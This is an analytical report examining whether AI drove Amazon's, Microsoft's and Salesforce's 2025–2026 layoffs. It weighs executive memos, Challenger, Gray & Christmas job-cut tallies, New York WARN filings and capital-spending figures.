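In late November, more than 1,000 Amazon employees backed an open letter to Jassy and his leadership team. The staff group Amazon Employees for Climate Justice organised the letter, which warns that Amazon's "all-costs-justified, warp-speed approach" to AI will do "staggering damage to democracy, to our jobs, and to the earth".

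The group had begun gathering signatures in October, the month of the layoffs, according to HR Grapevine's *1,000 Amazon staff sign letter to raise alarm over AI impact* (2025). The signatories, whom the group listed by job title but not by name, included senior engineers, product leaders, marketing staff and warehouse workers. More than 2,400 people outside Amazon, some of them at Google and Apple, also supported the letter.

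Much of the letter is about climate goals and surveillance. On jobs, Fortune (2025) reported that the employees complained Amazon was forcing them to use AI while working towards cutting staff so it could invest more in it. They wrote that "work with it or be replaced" had become a mantra in their workplaces. Their complaint combines two of the links to AI. Employees feared that the tools they had to use would eventually do their jobs, as Jassy's June note had anticipated. They also believed that Amazon was already cutting jobs to pay for AI, which Jassy had denied on the call.

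Fewer than one in 1,000 Amazon employees signed the letter. They chose to sign, so their views may not be typical, and an engineer who loses colleagues doesn't necessarily know why the company let them go. The letter is better evidence of how employees received Jassy's explanation, since the signatories still blamed AI a month after he had attributed the cuts to culture.

*Amazon Employees Say Its AI Strategy Threatens Jobs and the Environment* (Shibu, 2025) reports that their demands included working groups of non-managers to deal with AI-related layoffs. Amazon defended its spending on AI and its climate record. On job cuts linked to AI, a spokesperson pointed Fortune to Galetti's memo, which offers severance pay and help finding another job but gives employees no say in which work AI should take over.

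## Amazon, January 2026: a further 16,000 jobs not attributed to AI

On 28 January 2026, three months after its October announcement, Amazon said it would cut about 16,000 more corporate jobs. These cuts fall outside the 2025 totals, but Amazon presented them as the rest of the same reorganisation. In a memo on Amazon's website, Beth Galetti, the head of human resources, wrote that many teams had settled their changes in October, while others "did not complete that work until now".

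The two rounds add up to 30,000 jobs, or 8.6% of Amazon's 350,000 corporate employees. GeekWire called this the largest workforce reduction in the company's history. It was slightly larger than the 27,000 jobs cut in 2022 and 2023, which were about 8% of a somewhat smaller corporate workforce.

### One programme in two parts

Galetti's account is believable because there were signs of a second round before January. Reuters had reported in October that Amazon planned as many as 30,000 cuts, the total of the two announcements. Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas also thought that most of the job cuts employers announced in January had been planned at the end of 2025.

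Amazon's severance costs also suggest, though they don't prove, that the company carried out a single plan in stages. It set aside $1.8 billion in the quarter before the October announcement and $730 million in the quarter before the January one. If each sum paid for one round, severance averaged about $129,000 per job in October and only $46,000 in January, an odd difference between two groups of office workers on similar terms. The two sums average $84,000 across all 30,000 jobs. At that rate, the October round would have cost about $1.2 billion, leaving about $600 million of the first charge for people who didn't learn they were losing their jobs until January.

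### What changed between the two memos

In January, Galetti gave the same aims as in October and referred employees back to what she had told them then. Her two messages differ mainly in what she wrote about AI and how she described the number of jobs.

| | 28 October 2025 | 28 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | "An overall reduction" of about 14,000 roles | Reductions that "will impact approximately 16,000 roles" |
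| Aims | Less bureaucracy, fewer layers, more ownership | The same |
| AI | A reason for Amazon to be leaner | Not mentioned |
| Hiring | Continues in some areas | Continues in "strategic areas" |
| Further cuts | More layers to remove in 2026 | No plan for broad cuts every few months |

In October, Galetti wrote that the world was changing quickly and named AI as the cause. Her January memo referred only to "a world that's changing faster than ever". She may well have had AI in mind again, but she said nothing about its part in the decision.

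She may have left AI out to avoid a repeat of the reaction to the first memo. Many news outlets had taken one paragraph about competition to mean that AI was replacing staff, and two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive, had to tell analysts that the reason for the cuts was culture.

Some coverage still linked the January cuts to AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon cuts about 16,000 corporate jobs in the latest round of layoffs* said near the top that Amazon planned to use generative AI "to replace corporate workers". That is a blunt version of Jassy's June 2025 forecast, which was about efficiency gains over several years. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) kept closer to the memo and described Amazon as the latest company to target managers. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs* stated that Amazon's leaders hadn't discussed the effect of AI on either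 round, which is true of the January memo but not of October, when both Galetti and Jassy discussed it.

Galetti also described the numbers differently, which got less attention. The October figure was a net reduction, while the 16,000 is a gross one, and Amazon again gave most of the affected US employees 90 days to find another job at the company. The usual total of 30,000 therefore combines a net figure with a gross one, so it is a fair measure of the size of the programme but not of how much Amazon's office staff shrank.

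### How Challenger, Gray & Christmas treated the cut

Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 108,435 announced job cuts in January and attributed 7,624 of them to "Artificial Intelligence", so that category can't include all of Amazon's 16,000. The firm also counted 4,701 cuts in the chemical industry, mostly from the manufacturer Dow, which had cited AI and automation. If Dow's cuts were counted under AI, as seems likely, they made up more than half of the category and left little room for any of Amazon's.

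The firm didn't publish the reason it assigned to Amazon, but its table allows a good guess. Only three categories had more than 16,000 cuts:

- "Contract Loss" had 30,784, which the UPS cuts explain.
- "Market/Economic Conditions" had 28,392.
- "Restructuring" had 20,044.

The firm wrote that Amazon was cutting the jobs "as it restructures its layers of management", so "Restructuring" is by far the most likely category for them. If so, Amazon accounts for 80% of that category.

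Despite Jassy's forecast, Andy Challenger thought the January cut was "due more to over hiring and reducing layers" than to AI. AI may still have played a smaller part, which a table with one reason per cut can't show. Galetti didn't mention over-hiring in her January memo, so Challenger must have taken that reason from somewhere else, perhaps Jassy's October remarks about growing too fast. His firm's view of a cut therefore doesn't always rest on the announcement alone.

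The firm attributed 7% of January's cuts to AI. If it had included Amazon's 16,000, the share would have been 22%, and the headlines would have been about AI. Instead, Wallace (2026), in *The job market was already ‘slim pickings.’*, led with weak demand for workers and noted that Amazon and UPS together made up about 40% of the month's total.

The firm can therefore record two halves of one programme under different reasons. Amazon's October memo included a paragraph about AI, but its January memo did not. The firm's AI total for 2025 more than tripled in the last three months of the year, an increase large enough to include Amazon's 14,000 October cuts. If the firm did file those cuts under AI, they added 14,000 to the AI count and the January cuts added nothing, although the company, the executive and the stated aims were the same. The difference would reflect the wording of the memos,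 not a change in AI's role at Amazon.

### Smaller cuts in the autumn of 2026

Galetti had written that regular rounds of broad cuts were "not our plan", but warned that each team would keep making adjustments. The cuts Amazon confirmed that autumn fit this description.

The first cuts came in October, during one of Amazon's big sales events. *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026) reported that they affected customer service, support for independent sellers on Amazon's site, and retail engineering. *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported fewer than 1,000 cuts, in the United States, India and the United Kingdom.

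Amazon cut more jobs on 1 December, during its annual cloud conference in Las Vegas. Betz (2026), in *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*, reported that the cuts affected Kindle, books, human resources and Amazon Business, which sells to companies. EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026) gave two slightly different estimates of the number, "fewer than 1,000" from Reuters and a few hundred from GeekWire. Amazon said only that the number was relatively small.

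Even at the upper limit, the two autumn rounds come to fewer than 2,000 jobs, or under 0.6% of the corporate workforce. Amazon's 2 November notice of 95 layoffs in Washington state doesn't add to that total, since a spokesperson said those jobs were part of cuts already announced.

In December, Amazon again gave an organisational reason for the cuts. Its spokesman Brad Glasser said the company reviewed its team structures to make sure it was "best set up to move fast", according to KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026). He didn't mention AI in the statement.

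Replacement by AI is a more plausible explanation for the October 2026 cuts than for either of the large rounds. Salesforce says its AI agents took over similar work answering customers' and sellers' questions, and Jassy wrote in June 2025 that Amazon had rebuilt its customer service chatbot. But the names of the teams are weak evidence. To show that AI replaced these workers, Amazon would have to say how many questions its software now handles and how many still reach a person.

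### Jassy's 2026 letter to shareholders

Jassy linked AI to staffing in his 2026 letter to shareholders, where he wrote that six engineers had built a new inference engine called Mantle in 76 days. An inference engine is the software that runs a trained AI model when someone uses it. Mantle does this for Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud customers use AI models. According to *What Andy Jassy's shareholder letter tells us about his vision*, such a project would typically have taken 40 people a year.

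Six people working for 76 days is 456 person-days. Forty people working for 365 days is 14,600 person-days, or 32 times as many. No other example from Amazon shows nearly as large a difference. Jassy's evidence in June 2025 was mostly about warehouses, while this example is from software engineering, the occupation that lost the most jobs in Amazon's layoffs.

The comparison has the same weakness as Satya Nadella's example of the 11 developers behind Microsoft's Cowork. Nobody built Mantle without AI, so the figure of 40 people for a year is an estimate by a company that sells AI tools. Six engineers picked for an important project may also be much better than average, and small teams avoid some of the meetings and handovers that slow down large ones, as Jassy had argued since 2024 without citing AI.

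If a gain even a tenth that size were typical across Amazon, the company could do its existing engineering work with about a third of its engineers. It has cut far less than two-thirds of them. Either projects like Mantle are rare, or Amazon is using most of the time it saves to build more software.

In his letter to shareholders, Jassy wrote that Amazon had flattened its organisation to improve speed and ownership, the same reason Galetti had given for the layoffs. He did not say that AI had made the 30,000 jobs unnecessary, although he praised its capabilities in the same letter.

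### Whether the June 2025 forecast is coming true

Jassy forecast that Amazon's total corporate workforce would shrink over the next few years because of "efficiency gains from using AI extensively across the company" (Fortune, 2025).

The first part is hard to check because Amazon's published headcount doesn't separate out office workers, but the two memos give a rough range. The net reduction of 14,000 would take the office workforce from 350,000 to 336,000. If Amazon filled none of the 16,000 jobs it cut in January, and otherwise hired only to replace people who left, the total would be 320,000. The overall fall would be between 4% and 8.6%, before any growth in hiring later in the year.

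The account of Jassy's letter still gives the corporate workforce as about 350,000 after both rounds. This is probably the 2025 figure repeated, but it could also mean that Amazon had already hired as many people as it cut, as it seems to have done within about two years of the 2022 and 2023 layoffs. The workforce is probably smaller than when Jassy made his forecast, though nobody outside the company can be sure.

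The second part has much less support. AI improved enormously during 2026, and engineers at other companies were using it to rewrite very large programs in weeks or months. If it had been replacing Amazon's office workers on a large scale, the cuts should have grown over the year, but they became much smaller after January. Amazon could still be shrinking by not replacing people who leave, as Salesforce did in customer support, and that wouldn't show up in layoff announcements.

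The idea that Amazon cuts jobs to pay for AI has a similar problem. Amazon (2026) reported that in the year to September 2026, spending on property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, mainly because of AI, and free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to -$42.4 billion. At the $250,000 per job assumed earlier, all 30,000 cuts would save $7.5 billion a year, or 8% of the increase in spending. Amazon needed far more cash than in October 2025, yet it didn't make another large round of cuts. It may have been under little pressure to do so, because its operating margin of 13.9% was the highest in its history and its cloud sales were growing by 39%.

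So far, Jassy has probably been right that Amazon's corporate workforce would shrink, but he has not shown that AI is the reason. His forecast covered "the next few years", and only a year and a half has passed. It would be easier to test if Amazon published its corporate headcount each year, as Microsoft does by type of work, along with the number of people it hired.

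## How much of the AI total the three companies can account for

Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes a running total of job cuts for each reason, but not the reason it assigns to each employer's cuts. Subtracting the previous month's AI total from the current one gives the number of AI-attributed cuts added that month. Comparing these monthly figures with the companies' announcements shows which rounds of cuts could be in the AI total.

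On that evidence, the three companies probably account for about 43,000 of the 54,836 AI-attributed cuts in 2025, or 78%. The share is so high because the firm seems to have counted 30,000 cuts at Amazon in October, although the company had announced 14,000. Both the share and the Amazon count are inferred from published totals, and the firm's reports don't confirm them.

### The AI count month by month

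Almost all the AI-attributed cuts came in the second half of the year. The table of reasons in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2025* (2025) has no line for AI, and the firm's *Challenger Report June 2025* (2025) lists 75 cuts, all in June. By the end of July the total was 10,375, according to the firm's *Summer Lull Ends* (2025). It stayed there in August, when the firm recorded no AI-attributed cuts (*Challenger Report August 2025*, 2025).

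The last two columns below are an attempt to match the companies' rounds to the months.

| Month, 2025 | AI-attributed cuts | Total so far | Round that would fit | Cuts left over |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| January to May | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |
| June | 75 | 75 | None | 75 |
| July | 10,300 | 10,375 | Microsoft, 9,000 | 1,300 |
| August | 0 | 10,375 | None | 0 |
| September | 7,000 | 17,375 | Salesforce, 4,000 | 3,000 |
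| October | 31,039 | 48,414 | Amazon, 30,000 or 14,000 | 1,039 or 17,039 |
| November | 6,280 | 54,694 | None | 6,280 |
| December | 142 | 54,836 | None | 142 |

The matching assumes that the firm records all the cuts in each announcement under one reason. A gap of the right size is only weak evidence of a match, because other employers' cuts could account for it. The firm's figures by state and industry help narrow the possibilities.

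### Microsoft's May round is not in the AI total

Only 75 job cuts were attributed to AI in the first half of 2025, so that total cannot include the 6,000 cuts Microsoft made in May. This means that at most 9,000 of the 15,000 cuts often quoted for the company in 2025 can be attributed to AI.

The May cuts cannot be among the 20,000 that the firm recorded under "Technological Update", the heading labelled "possibly AI". The firm added nothing to that heading in May or June, so all 20,000 must come from announcements it had counted by the end of April. The Free Press Journal's *AI Boom Triggers Massive Layoffs* (2025) could give the impression that the May cuts belong there, because it mentions them shortly after the 20,000.

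Challenger, Gray & Christmas almost certainly counted those 20,000 cuts under "Restructuring" at first, then moved them to "Technological Update". Its *April 2025 Job Cuts Plunge* (2025) lists 67,627 restructuring cuts for January to April. A month later, the year's restructuring total was 62,015, including 14,388 new cuts from May. That leaves 47,627 for January to April, exactly 20,000 fewer than first reported. Such a round number suggests a single large announcement.

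The year-end total under the heading was 20,219, so nearly all of it seems to come from this one change. That makes the total a poor measure of how many employers were avoiding the word AI, as Andy Challenger suspected some were. It also weakens the upper estimate of 6.2% for AI's share of the year's cuts, which *Announced Job Layoffs Attributed to AI* (2026), from the economics blog Econbrowser, also gives. Most of the difference between 4.5% and 6.2% may depend on how the firm read one employer's plans.

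The firm probably listed Microsoft's May cuts under "Restructuring" or "Market/Economic Conditions", which had 35,909 cuts that month. It seems to have counted them in full. Washington state, where Microsoft has its headquarters, had 7,864 cuts in May, which leaves 1,864 for all other employers there after subtracting Microsoft's 6,000.

### Microsoft's July round probably is

Washington's total rose by 9,760 in July. Taking away Microsoft's 9,000 leaves 760, so the firm almost certainly counted this round in full too.

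Only three headings had room for 9,000 cuts that month:

- "Market/Economic Conditions" had 16,957.
- "Closing" had 13,084.
- "Artificial Intelligence" had 10,300.

"Restructuring", the obvious heading for a company that says it is removing management layers, had just 2,392.

Microsoft's cuts could reasonably have been filed under "Market/Economic Conditions". The May round can't have been filed under AI, and Microsoft explained both rounds in nearly the same words, so a consistent researcher would have put them under the same heading.

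The industry figures, however, make it more likely than not that the AI total includes Microsoft's cuts. Technology companies announced 13,037 cuts in July, or 4,037 without Microsoft. If Microsoft's cuts were not in the AI total, at least 6,263 of the 10,300 must have come from outside the technology industry. No other private industry had more than 5,044 cuts of any kind that month, so companies in several industries would have had to attribute cuts to AI at once, even though the firm had found only 75 such cuts nationwide in the first half of the year. Microsoft's round is a simpler explanation for the total.

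The remaining 1,300 may be layoffs at Recruit Holdings, the Japanese owner of the job sites Indeed and Glassdoor. In July, Recruit announced layoffs and linked them to "building a better job seeker and employer experience using AI", according to HR Dive (2025), which gives no number. The figure often quoted is 1,300. If that is correct, its cuts and Microsoft's would add up exactly to July's AI-attributed total. This would be good evidence that the total includes Microsoft's cuts too, although both companies' figures are rounded.

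The firm may have counted job cuts as AI cuts even when AI did not replace the workers. In its April 2026 report, it wrote that technology companies were often citing spending on AI, and argued that even where AI was not replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles" (quoted in investingLive, 2026). If the firm's researchers already thought this way in July 2025, Microsoft's record capital spending could have been enough for them to attribute its cuts to AI.

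### Salesforce fits September, if the firm counted it

Marc Benioff's podcast came out on 29 August, and most of the press coverage followed in early September. The firm recorded no AI-attributed cuts in August and 7,000 in September. Technology companies announced only 5,639 cuts in September, so they can't account for all 7,000, but the total could include Salesforce's 4,000.

The state figures are less useful for Salesforce than for Microsoft. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 9,287 cuts in September in California, where Salesforce is based. That total could include Salesforce's cuts, but California is so large that it could easily have reached the same total without them. The state had 20,565 cuts in August and 6,498 in June.

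The better argument for including Salesforce's 4,000 job cuts in the AI total is that Benioff said outright that he needed fewer people because of AI. If the firm counted the cuts at all, it would have had little reason to attribute them to anything else. It may not have counted them, since Salesforce made no formal announcement, but the firm does use public statements, and Benioff's podcast remark was one.

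### Amazon at 14,000 or at 30,000

October matters most because it contributed 57% of the year's AI-attributed cuts. Amazon announced about 14,000 job cuts on 28 October, the day after Reuters reported that it was planning as many as 30,000. After the announcement, Semafor (2025) still wrote that the 14,000 "could ultimately hit 30,000". In early November John Challenger, chief executive of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, spoke of "48,000 from UPS, potentially 30,000 from Amazon", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Layoffs rise to recession-like levels through October, new report says* (2025).

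His remark doesn't prove that the firm entered 30,000. He also gave 48,000 for UPS, and the firm can't have entered that number as a single entry. The October totals for Georgia, where UPS has its head office, and for warehousing, the industry that best fits the UPS cuts, were both slightly lower, at 46,710 and 47,878. He may have been repeating to reporters the numbers in the news.

The Washington state figures are better evidence. The table below subtracts Microsoft's and Amazon's large rounds from each month's total, leaving the cuts by all other employers. Amazon belongs in the technology column because Blumenfeld listed its January cuts under that industry. The firm's October hiring table also suggests that it classes Amazon as technology, since it shows 250,466 planned jobs in that industry and Amazon announced 250,000 seasonal jobs that month.

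| Month | Round taken out | Washington cuts left | Technology cuts left |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| May 2025 | Microsoft, 6,000 | 1,864 | 4,598 |
| June 2025 | None | 1,268 | 1,498 |
| July 2025 | Microsoft, 9,000 | 760 | 4,037 |
| August 2025 | None | 2,090 | 12,988 |
| September 2025 | None | 8,936 | 5,639 |
| October 2025 | Amazon, 14,000 | 26,108 | 19,281 |
| October 2025 | Amazon, 30,000 | 10,108 | 3,281 |
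| November and December 2025 | None | 1,285 | 13,286 |
| January 2026 | Amazon, 16,000 | 3,526 | 6,291 |

If the firm entered 14,000 for Amazon, other employers in Washington must have announced 26,108 cuts in October. That is nearly three times as many as in any other month in the table, and more than their total for the first nine months of the year, which was about 22,550 excluding Microsoft's 15,000. Cuts on that scale in one state would have made the news. If the firm entered 30,000 for Amazon, other employers announced 10,108, which is high but close to September's figure.

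The technology industry's figures are consistent with this, but would not be conclusive on their own. The industry had announced 27,021 cuts in April, so 19,281 cuts without most of Amazon's would have been unusual but not unprecedented.

An entry of 30,000 for Amazon must be under "Artificial Intelligence", where it would make up 97% of October's AI total. The tables from Challenger, Gray & Christmas show only two headings large enough to hold it that month, "Cost-Cutting" with 50,437 cuts and "Artificial Intelligence" with 31,039. Georgia, where UPS is based, went from 975 cuts in September to 46,710 in October, so the UPS entry was probably above 40,000, and only "Cost-Cutting" had room for it. That leaves about 10,000 at most under "Cost-Cutting", too few for Amazon.

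This argument would fail if the firm split either company's cuts between several headings. Even then, the source of the 31,039 cuts attributed to AI in a single month would need explaining.

The firm would have contradicted Andy Jassy's denial of a week earlier by listing Amazon's cuts under AI. But Beth Galetti's memo had mentioned AI, and much of the press had already linked the cuts to it.

If the firm had already entered 30,000 Amazon cuts in October, the 16,000 it added in January 2026 brought its count to 46,000 for a programme of 30,000. It did not correct the October figure afterwards. The January report still gives October's total as 153,074, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) still gives 54,836 AI-attributed cuts for 2025. If the October entry was 30,000, then 16,000 of those AI-attributed cuts, or 29%, were jobs that Amazon had not yet announced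 it would cut.

### The companies' share of the total

The estimate depends on which of the matches are right. These are the main combinations, as shares of 54,836:

| Rounds in the AI total | Amazon at 14,000 | Amazon at 30,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Amazon, Microsoft (July) and Salesforce | 27,000 (49%) | 43,000 (78%) |
| Amazon and Microsoft (July) | 23,000 (42%) | 39,000 (71%) |
| Amazon and Salesforce | 18,000 (33%) | 34,000 (62%) |
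| Amazon only | 14,000 (26%) | 30,000 (55%) |

The right-hand column is much more likely, because of the Washington figures. The best single estimate in that column is 43,000, but it is less certain that the AI total includes Microsoft's and Salesforce's cuts than that it includes Amazon's. Even if it includes neither, Amazon alone would account for more than half of it.

Removing the apparent overcount of 16,000 Amazon jobs, which the company had not yet announced, would lower the year's AI total to 38,836. The three companies would still account for most of it, with 27,000 jobs, or 70%.

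### When a few announcements make up most of a national figure

If the estimate is right, Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce accounted for most of the 55,000 AI-attributed job cuts. All other employers in the country together would then have announced 11,836, about 1% of the cuts from all causes that year. News stories used the three companies to illustrate the 55,000, which suggests that many other employers were doing the same thing.

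The national AI total therefore depends heavily on how the firm classified Amazon's October cuts. If it had filed them under "Restructuring", as it probably did with the January ones, the AI total for 2025 would have been 24,836, or 2.1% of all cuts instead of 4.5%. That would still exceed the 16,989 it recorded in 2023 and 2024 combined, so employers were citing AI more often in 2025, but the increase would have looked much smaller.

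Reading anything into month-to-month changes also becomes risky. On 31 October, Axios reported that AI was not yet among the year's top three reasons for layoffs. The firm's total was then 17,375, and a week later it was 48,414. The monthly count went from zero in August to 31,039 in October and back to 142 in December. AI's effect on office work can't have risen and vanished that quickly, so the count mostly reflects when a few large companies made their announcements.

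The total of 54,836 is also not a count of jobs that employers judged AI could do. Amazon's and Microsoft's rounds would make up 39,000 of it, and executives at both companies said that AI was not the main cause. Among the three companies, only Salesforce's chief executive said directly that AI had taken over the work, and its 4,000 cuts are equal to 7% of the total. When the firm published its January count, Andy Challenger said of layoffs, "It's difficult to say how big an impact AI is having."

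Large announcements can dominate the firm's overall count too. Amazon, UPS and Dow accounted for almost half the cuts in January 2026, according to Transport Topics' *Companies Announce Most Job Cuts for Any January Since 2009* (2026). But one entry of 30,000 has a larger effect on a smaller category, making up more than half of a category with 55,000 cuts in a year and 2.5% of the total of 1.2 million.

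The 2026 figures are harder to attribute to a single company. AI was the leading reason for job cuts in every month from March to July, which would take a series of announcements, whereas one announcement can produce a month like October 2025. Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May alone, 40% of that month's total, but only 3,462 in August. The year's count had reached 116,175 by the end of August, according to the firm's *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026).

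## Whether other evidence supports the AI explanation

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts what employers announce, so its total can't show why Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce cut jobs in 2025. Headcounts, company accounts, official filings and labour-market studies provide separate evidence. Most of it suggests that AI was replacing few workers that year, but much of it covers the whole economy and is too coarse to test the AI explanation at three companies.

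### Hiring too many people during the pandemic

All three companies grew very quickly between 2019 and 2022 and then almost stopped growing. The headcounts below come from their annual and quarterly reports. Microsoft's figures are for June of each year. Amazon's are for December 2019, December 2022 and September 2025, and Salesforce's are for January 2020, 2023 and 2025.

| Company | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 | Change, 2019 to 2022 | Change, 2022 to 2025 |
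|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 798,000 | 1,541,000 | 1,578,000 | +93% | +2% |
| Microsoft | 144,000 | 221,000 | 228,000 | +53% | +3% |
| Salesforce | 49,000 | 79,390 | 76,453 | +62% | −4% |

Companies that hire this fast probably make some mistakes. *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’* (Zillman, 2026) quotes Chris Martin, a researcher at the job site Glassdoor, as saying that layoffs at healthy companies may be "a little bit of a hangover effect" from the years when employers competed fiercely for staff.

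The timing of the 2025 cuts makes pandemic overhiring a less convincing explanation. The three companies had already cut about 45,000 jobs between them in 2022 and 2023, which was the obvious time to correct it. Microsoft's revenue then rose 42%, from $198 billion in the year to June 2022 to about $281 billion three years later, while its staff grew by 3%, partly because it bought the games company Activision Blizzard. Revenue is only a loose measure of how much work there is, but it grew so much faster than staff that any surplus Microsoft had in 2022 should have been much smaller by 2025.

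Over-hiring is a more convincing explanation at Amazon, where Andy Jassy complained about surplus managers a year before the October cuts. But Amazon seems to have rebuilt its office staff after the first layoffs, so the surplus can't all date from the pandemic.

Martin also said that some companies that are doing well cut jobs simply to raise their profits, not to correct a past mistake. This would fit all three companies, but it is almost impossible for outsiders to test.

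Moving jobs abroad is a weaker explanation, at least for Microsoft. In the year to June 2026, its headcount fell both in the United States and abroad, and the US share of its workforce fell only slightly, from 54.8% to 54.3%. These figures exclude contractors, so they would not show work that Microsoft outsourced to firms in other countries.

### Payroll savings and the cost of AI

The companies could also have cut jobs to help pay for AI. The table compares a year of capital spending with the payroll that the 2025 cuts would save in a full year, using the cost per job assumed earlier for each company.

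| Company | Jobs cut | Assumed cost per job | Payroll saved | Capital spending | Saving as a share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 14,000 | $250,000 | $3.5 billion | $125 billion | 2.8% |
| Microsoft | 15,000 | $250,000 | $3.75 billion | $80 billion | 4.7% |
| Salesforce | 4,000 | $100,000 | $0.4 billion | $0.66 billion | 61% |

The capital spending figure for Amazon is its finance chief's forecast for 2025. Microsoft's figure is the estimate for the year to June 2025 that Brad Smith discussed, and Salesforce's comes from its accounts for the year to January 2025.

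Layoffs alone can't pay for the data centres. If each job cut saved $250,000, Amazon would have to cut 500,000 office jobs to cover $125 billion, and it has only about 350,000. Microsoft would have to cut 320,000 jobs, well over its entire staff.

That comparison slightly understates the support for the funding explanation, because an employee's pay reduces reported profit in the year the company pays it, while the cost of a data centre is spread over the years it is in use. If the average building or chip lasts six years (an assumed figure), $125 billion of spending adds about $21 billion to Amazon's annual costs. A saving of $3.5 billion offsets 17% of that. For Microsoft, the added cost is about $13 billion a year, and the saving offsets 28%.

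An executive trying to protect a profit margin would care about amounts of that size. Amy Hood and Smith both described this kind of pressure at Microsoft. So AI spending may well have made the companies keener to cut jobs, even though the cuts paid for very little of it.

Amazon's savings also came late. The *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* in its annual report put severance costs for 2025 at about $2.7 billion, and the people in Washington state who lost their jobs in October stayed on the payroll until at least late January. The October cuts therefore reduced Amazon's profit in 2025. They would add to profit from 2026. Zillman reported that the company expected capital spending that year to exceed $200 billion, up 60%. That increase, about $75 billion, is more than 20 times the annual saving.

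Salesforce looks different because it isn't building data centres on anything like the scale of Amazon or Microsoft. Its saving from the job cuts would cover more than half of its capital spending, but the company could just as easily have used the money for acquisitions or share buybacks.

Some other companies have said more plainly than Amazon or Microsoft that they were cutting jobs to pay for AI. Atlassian, which makes project management software, said in March 2026 that cutting 1,600 jobs would "self-fund further investment in AI", and the design software company Autodesk made a similar announcement in January, according to The Irish Times.

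### What employers tell New York State

A company might explain its layoffs differently to investors and on a government form, and New York is the best place to check. In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's labour department to collect more information from employers that file WARN layoff notices. Since March 2025, the form has included a checkbox for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick it must name the technology, according to the National Law Review.

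In almost a year, 162 employers in New York filed more than 750 layoff notices covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none ticked the box for technological innovation or automation, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) notes that Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley all left the box blank, although all three had discussed adopting AI tools.

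Taken literally, Amazon's answer goes further than Jassy's denial that AI was the main reason for the October cuts, because the form asks whether automation contributed at all. A company could answer yes even if AI was a minor reason.

The blank box is still weak evidence, partly because employers gain nothing by ticking it. Sarah Rodehorst, chief executive of the human resources company Onwards HR, told Bloomberg that attributing layoffs to AI carried "real reputational risk", according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) had warned of this problem in the week Hochul announced the plan.

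The wording also gives employers a lot of discretion. A company that cuts jobs to pay for data centres, or to remove a layer of managers, can truthfully answer no. It isn't clear how a company should answer if it expects software to take over the work next year. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, said the checkbox will be only a formality until the state explains what counts and whether an answer is mandatory (Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

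New York is also a small sample. Amazon's notices there covered 660 workers, about 2% of its 30,000 cuts. If AI's 4.5% share of national job cuts in 2025 had applied to the state's notices, employers there would have attributed nearly 1,300 layoffs to automation. But a few large employers probably account for most of that national share, so a total of zero is much less surprising given that Amazon left the automation box blank.

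A ticked box would have been worth far more, since the employer would have been admitting something against its own interest.

Employers have less reason to hide AI layoffs from a survey than from the state, because surveys don't publish individual companies' answers. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked businesses in and around New York City about AI in August 2025, between Microsoft's July cuts and Amazon's in October. Many more were using AI than a year before, but very few had laid anyone off because of it, according to the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics. They were more likely to retrain existing staff. Some had reduced hiring because of AI, while others were hiring people who could use it. The survey does not identify Amazon or any other company, but it weakens the argument that AI layoffs were common in 2025 and that employers were merely hiding them from the state.

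### The argument that companies exaggerate AI's role

The research firm Oxford Economics argued in January 2026 that companies were not replacing workers with AI on a significant scale. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* that the firm suspected some companies of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story". Crediting AI can make a chief executive look forward-thinking and avoids the embarrassment of admitting to weak sales or careless hiring.

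Oxford Economics pointed out that AI-attributed cuts in 2025 averaged about 4,600 a month, or roughly 0.3% of the 1.5 million to 1.8 million US workers who lose their jobs in a typical month. It also argued that if AI were doing the work of people who had left, output per remaining worker should have been growing faster, but its growth had recently slowed.

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, tracked how quickly the mix of occupations in the United States was changing and how long people from jobs highly exposed to AI stayed unemployed. Neither measure showed a major disruption. The lab wrote that its data suggests the anxiety about AI "remains largely speculative" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*).

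These are good reasons to doubt that AI was causing mass unemployment, but we can learn very little from them about three companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce cut about 33,000 jobs in 2025. Even if all those jobs were in the United States, they would make up only 0.02% of the jobs held by its roughly 160 million workers. AI could have replaced all 4,000 Salesforce support workers without visibly changing the national figures.

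The argument about motives applies more directly to the companies. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, told Rogelberg that no chief executive would tell investors he had misjudged the economy. He would say instead that "the world is changing quickly" and that the company had to be the right size to win the future. Beth Galetti's October memo made nearly the same argument. But a company really worried about faster competitors would write much the same memo, so the resemblance doesn't show that she was hiding anything.

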